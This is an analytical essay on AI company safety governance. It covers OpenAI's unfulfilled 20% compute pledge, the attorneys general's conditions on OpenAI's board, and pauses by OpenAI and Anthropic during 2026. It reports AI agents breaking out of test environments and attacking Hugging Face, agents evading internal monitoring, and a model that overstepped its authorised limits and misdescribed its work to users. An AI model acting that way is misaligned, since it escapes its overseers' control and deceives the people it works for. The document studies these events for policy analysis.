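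This work needs people who understand both the models and the companies. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff, and warned that ordinary government pay and slow recruitment would drive good candidates elsewhere. They also said the office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of following developments at the frontier. Such an office would probably check whether a company had filed its model report, but have little time to find out whether anyone at the company had read it before the launch.

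## OpenAI from 2023 to 2026 under a voluntary pledge, legal conditions and incidents

The EU's regulators have only begun to ask how AI companies make decisions about safety, but much is already public about OpenAI. In July 2023 it promised a share of its computing power to long-term safety research. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it accept conditions on how its directors handle safety. In 2026 its AI agents broke into outside systems. Sam Altman was chief executive for almost all of this time, so a change of leader cannot explain much of the difference in how the company responded to these events. But OpenAI also grew very fast and had more to lose by 2026, which could explain some of the difference.

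### A fifth of the computing power

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It gave itself four years and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date". Compute is computing power, mainly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

The promise was less precise than it sounded. The 20% applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the total as the company bought more chips. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute to the research, so it could have counted their work towards the pledge. It never set a yearly amount. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or very little until the fourth year.

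OpenAI could have kept its pledge while giving safety research a shrinking share of its computing power. Suppose it had secured 100 units by July 2023 and planned to give safety research 20 of them, at 5 a year. If it used 50 units in total in the first year and doubled its use each year after that, safety research's share would have fallen from 10% in the first year to 1.25% in the fourth.

By most accounts, OpenAI did not keep even that version of the pledge. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. Senior executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Top management was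 therefore choosing between safety research and other uses of the same chips.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) gives a more exact figure, stating that OpenAI left the team with 1% to 2%. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* attributes the number to a New Yorker investigation. The figure calls for some caution because Kahn's source mentioned "1% or 2%" only as one way the company might have interpreted its own promise.

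Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He resigned in May 2024, days after Sutskever left, and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its members, about 25 people, to other work, less than a year after announcing the team.

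Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and defended a different approach, with more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that the company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. One argument for this is that people who work beside the engineers can influence a model earlier. But the researchers lost their own leader and budget, and it became harder for outsiders to tell how much the company spent on their work.

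The most likely reason OpenAI made the pledge was to attract and keep staff. Two prominent researchers led the team, and the announcement also advertised jobs. No law required the pledge, and there was no penalty for breaking it. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Kahn's sources said the team then had nobody with enough influence to get it more chips, although one of them said the shortage had started earlier. American equal-opportunity officers in the 1970s could cite the law when a manager resisted them, whereas the Superalignment team could rely only on a blog post and Sutskever's standing.

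### What two attorneys general required

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it was planning to become a conventional business. Because it was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, the attorneys general of both states could object. They agreed, on conditions, to let the nonprofit reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission written into its charter.

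These conditions bind only OpenAI, so they are not a mandated minimum, but they go further in regulating the board than California's frontier AI law or the EU's code. The conditions in the table come from the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The evidence comes mainly from a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose lawyers considered the restructuring a major loss for the public.

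| Condition | Evidence by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | The rule is in the company's charter, but no decision is publicly known to have turned on it |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it | The committee had formally requested two delays |
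| The committee's chair attends the company's board meetings but is not a member of that board | Zico Kolter holds the post |
| Within a year, a second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | OpenAI had not named one, with about a month left |
| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs | No public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company |
| The company reports publicly every year on progress towards its mission | The first report was almost due |

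Under an unusual rule, OpenAI's directors must ignore financial losses when they decide whether a model is safe enough, even if a month's delay would cost the company $500 million. But a director who wants to release a model early could still appeal to OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and argue that a delay harms humanity by letting a less careful rival take the lead. OpenAI's leaders have also argued that releasing AI widely makes it safer (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

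Most of the directors sit on both boards, so they must look after the company's finances in one meeting and disregard them in another. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run companies that are OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain thought might create conflicts of interest.

The committee's power to stop a release is one of the six signs of priority, and neither California's frontier AI law nor the EU's code requires it. The power predates the attorneys general's conditions, as the California agreement refers to authority that the nonprofit's board had given the committee in September 2024, and to "current practice". The conditions mainly made this power harder to take away, since the nonprofit must warn California before any material change. The agreement sets no fines and sends disputes to a court in San Francisco. When the states approved the deal, CalMatters' *OpenAI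 just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that important questions about its safeguards remained unanswered.

### Whether the committee has used its power

The best evidence is sworn testimony, which deserves more weight than a company's blog post. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". At other times, he said, its questions had held up a release while the company gathered more data. He recalled no resistance. His testimony suggests the committee does more than read reports.

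Kolter did not say when the two delays took place or what caused them. The committee had held its powers for more than a year before the attorneys general wrote them into an agreement, so either delay could have come before the agreement. A delay that the company accepted without argument may also have been only a minor setback.

There is also no public evidence that the committee ordered any of the pauses later in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the committee may oversee the company's safety decisions, but does not explain when it must do so. OpenAI did assign the committee to oversee its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. It is not known whether the committee had heard about earlier failures to contain OpenAI's agents. Its members are part-time directors with no staff of their own, so they depend largely on what the company tells them, as Boeing's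 directors did.

Not For Private Gain also describes a change in OpenAI's written promises. In May 2026 the company published a Frontier Governance Framework, meant to satisfy California's law and the EU's code. Its older Preparedness Framework, which contains stricter commitments, remained in force as a separate document. In the older framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of danger, and provides for outside evaluations. The new one lacks the promise to stop and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders.

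OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a legally enforceable document that promises less than their voluntary one. Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary commitments first. OpenAI published its legally enforceable document three months after a watchdog accused it of breaking the Preparedness Framework. The timing strengthens the argument that legal enforcement makes companies promise less, although OpenAI's lawyers might have advised separating the commitments even without the complaint.

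### Decisions before and after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 look very different on either side of July.

| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test | Staff advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4–7 July | The agents crashed an internal server | Repaired the server and resumed testing |
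| Mid-July | The agents attacked Hugging Face | Noticed about a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public |
| August | A new model, Astra, approached the "critical" level for cyberattacks | Paused some training and testing, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August |
| September | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error | Paused training of its most capable models until 1 October |
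| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of internal standards | Held back its release |

In the weeks before the attack, staff kept to the testing schedule despite warnings, and the software that monitors models' reasoning was not running on these tests. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time, and there is no evidence that Altman or the board knew of them. If nobody told them, the company had much the same weakness that the expert panel found at Boeing.

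OpenAI paused in August because the attack had shown that it could not reliably contain its agents, and because under its Preparedness Framework, a critical model is a reason to stop. This is some evidence for voluntary frameworks, since a rule OpenAI wrote for itself seems to have affected what it did. But the framework, which OpenAI had last revised in April 2025, contained no safeguards for a critical model, so the company had to work them out when it already had one.

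Another breach led directly to the September pause. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their test environments, and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI itself decided when it had met that condition, and training resumed in less than two weeks.

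The pause was short, but some of the resulting restrictions have lasted. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes training the company's models offline. Working without the live internet deprives engineers of something useful every day, so this restriction is stronger evidence of the company's priorities than the pause is. There are still gaps. METR and Redwood Research had found ways for agents to avoid monitoring inside OpenAI, and had not verified the repairs when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on them. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

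### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to the strongest sign of priority, a choice of safety over revenue. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits or for telling users honestly what it had done. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports her view that a model that persists when it meets an obstacle gets more done but is also more likely to do something nobody allowed. NPR attributes the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, so staff appear to have been the immediate cause.

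Holding the model back protected OpenAI's product as well as the public, because businesses do not want an agent that ignores instructions and then misdescribes its work. The timing also suited the company. OpenAI announced the delay the day before a White House meeting on AI, when a display of caution was useful. It also still had a new model to sell, since AFP reported that it had begun releasing an earlier one, GPT-6 Astra, that same month.

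Even so, OpenAI gave up a launch that no regulator had forbidden. It could have released the model with a warning, as software companies often do. Two years earlier, its executives had refused to give its safety team chips. The most likely explanation for the change is that the summer's incidents had made the danger concrete and meant that another failure would be very embarrassing.

Legal action mostly came afterwards. California did not treat the Hugging Face attack as reportable under its AI law. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). By the time he sued in November, OpenAI had already tightened its training and held back the model. He is seeking $2,500 per violation, along with court-ordered monitoring and secure testing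 (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). Executives may have expected a lawsuit from July onwards and acted partly to weaken it, but existing legal duties did not by themselves require the pauses.

Investors' role is even less clear. No investor is publicly known to have asked OpenAI to slow down. The company was reportedly planning to go public in 2027 or sooner, which gave it reason both to keep launching products and to avoid another scandal.

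Staff influence had limits. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had warned that new model designs might be harder to understand and control. The company told The Wall Street Journal (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*) that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation. Whoever is right, colleagues with similar worries now have a reason to hesitate before discussing them with outsiders.

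### Anthropic's pauses

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It still paused some work when something went wrong, which suggests that a written pledge is a poor predictor of what executives will do after an incident. But it stopped only the activities closest to the failure, while the abandoned pledge had covered development as a whole. OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering training of all its most capable models, but probably shorter.

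OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals with different histories and boards, yet both acted within weeks of discovering that their models had broken into other organisations. The incidents therefore explain the timing better than anything particular to OpenAI. Anthropic paused even though the attorneys general's conditions applied only to OpenAI.

### Can a safety culture come before regulation?

Arbel, a law professor, thinks a safety culture can develop before the law requires it. By culture he means the attitudes that govern what people do "when no one is looking". After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which he says instilled professional safety norms before regulators made them into rules. He also points to Volvo, which made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959, nine years before American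 law required belts in new cars.

He concludes that governments should reward safety as well as, or before, requiring it. A tax credit for safety research would make little difference to a rich company's finances, but it might affect which team gets the next batch of chips. He cites OpenAI's 20% pledge as an example of the problem. Rewards would also strengthen the "safety factions" that he believes exist inside every American AI company. This is close to legitimation, except that staff could cite a subsidy instead of a law.

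The nuclear institute worked alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already licensed every commercial reactor in the country and could order one to close. In 1987 the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had slept on duty. A company that ignored the institute's advice therefore risked trouble with an agency that could stop it earning money. The institute's example shows that an industry can write better norms than its regulator has, but not that companies would follow them without the regulator.

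Competition is another difference. In 1979, most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. They also had a common interest in preventing another accident, which might turn the public against every reactor. AI developers share this interest in preventing accidents, but they compete for the same customers, and sharing a safety lesson may reveal how a model works. Anthropic, for instance, gave METR's staff broad access to its systems but told its own employees not to share model designs with them.

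Volvo is also a less encouraging example than it looks. Arbel himself recounts that Ford had sold seat belts as an optional extra in 1956 and gained no advantage from them, even though drivers could see the belts and understand what they were for. Customers can hardly tell whether a model is likely to break out of a test environment, so a developer that prevents this has less to advertise.

The nuclear industry founded its institute only after an accident, and OpenAI likewise changed most after one. But unlike the American AI industry so far, the nuclear industry had a strong national regulator to keep up the pressure after the fear faded.

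### The call for national rules and the White House accord

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The company gave up little by making this call, as with its August request for a stricter California law, and it may simply have preferred one national law to many state ones. Its decision later in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of its priorities.

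No such law followed. On 29 September President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers similar subjects to the rules for large American banks, but has no supervisor who can punish a company for leaving a post empty. OpenAI already had a board committee on safety, so the auditors were the most likely source of change there.

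On 12 September, Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, that would give each "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use. The company presented this as fulfilling the White House accord. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but pointed out that partial access is less than Altman had promised.

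The 20% pledge similarly shrank after it was announced, but this time outsiders will be able to see more of what the company delivers. Apollo is sending six people for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. The rules on interviews are stricter, as Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. If an engineer told Apollo that an executive had overruled a safety objection, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.
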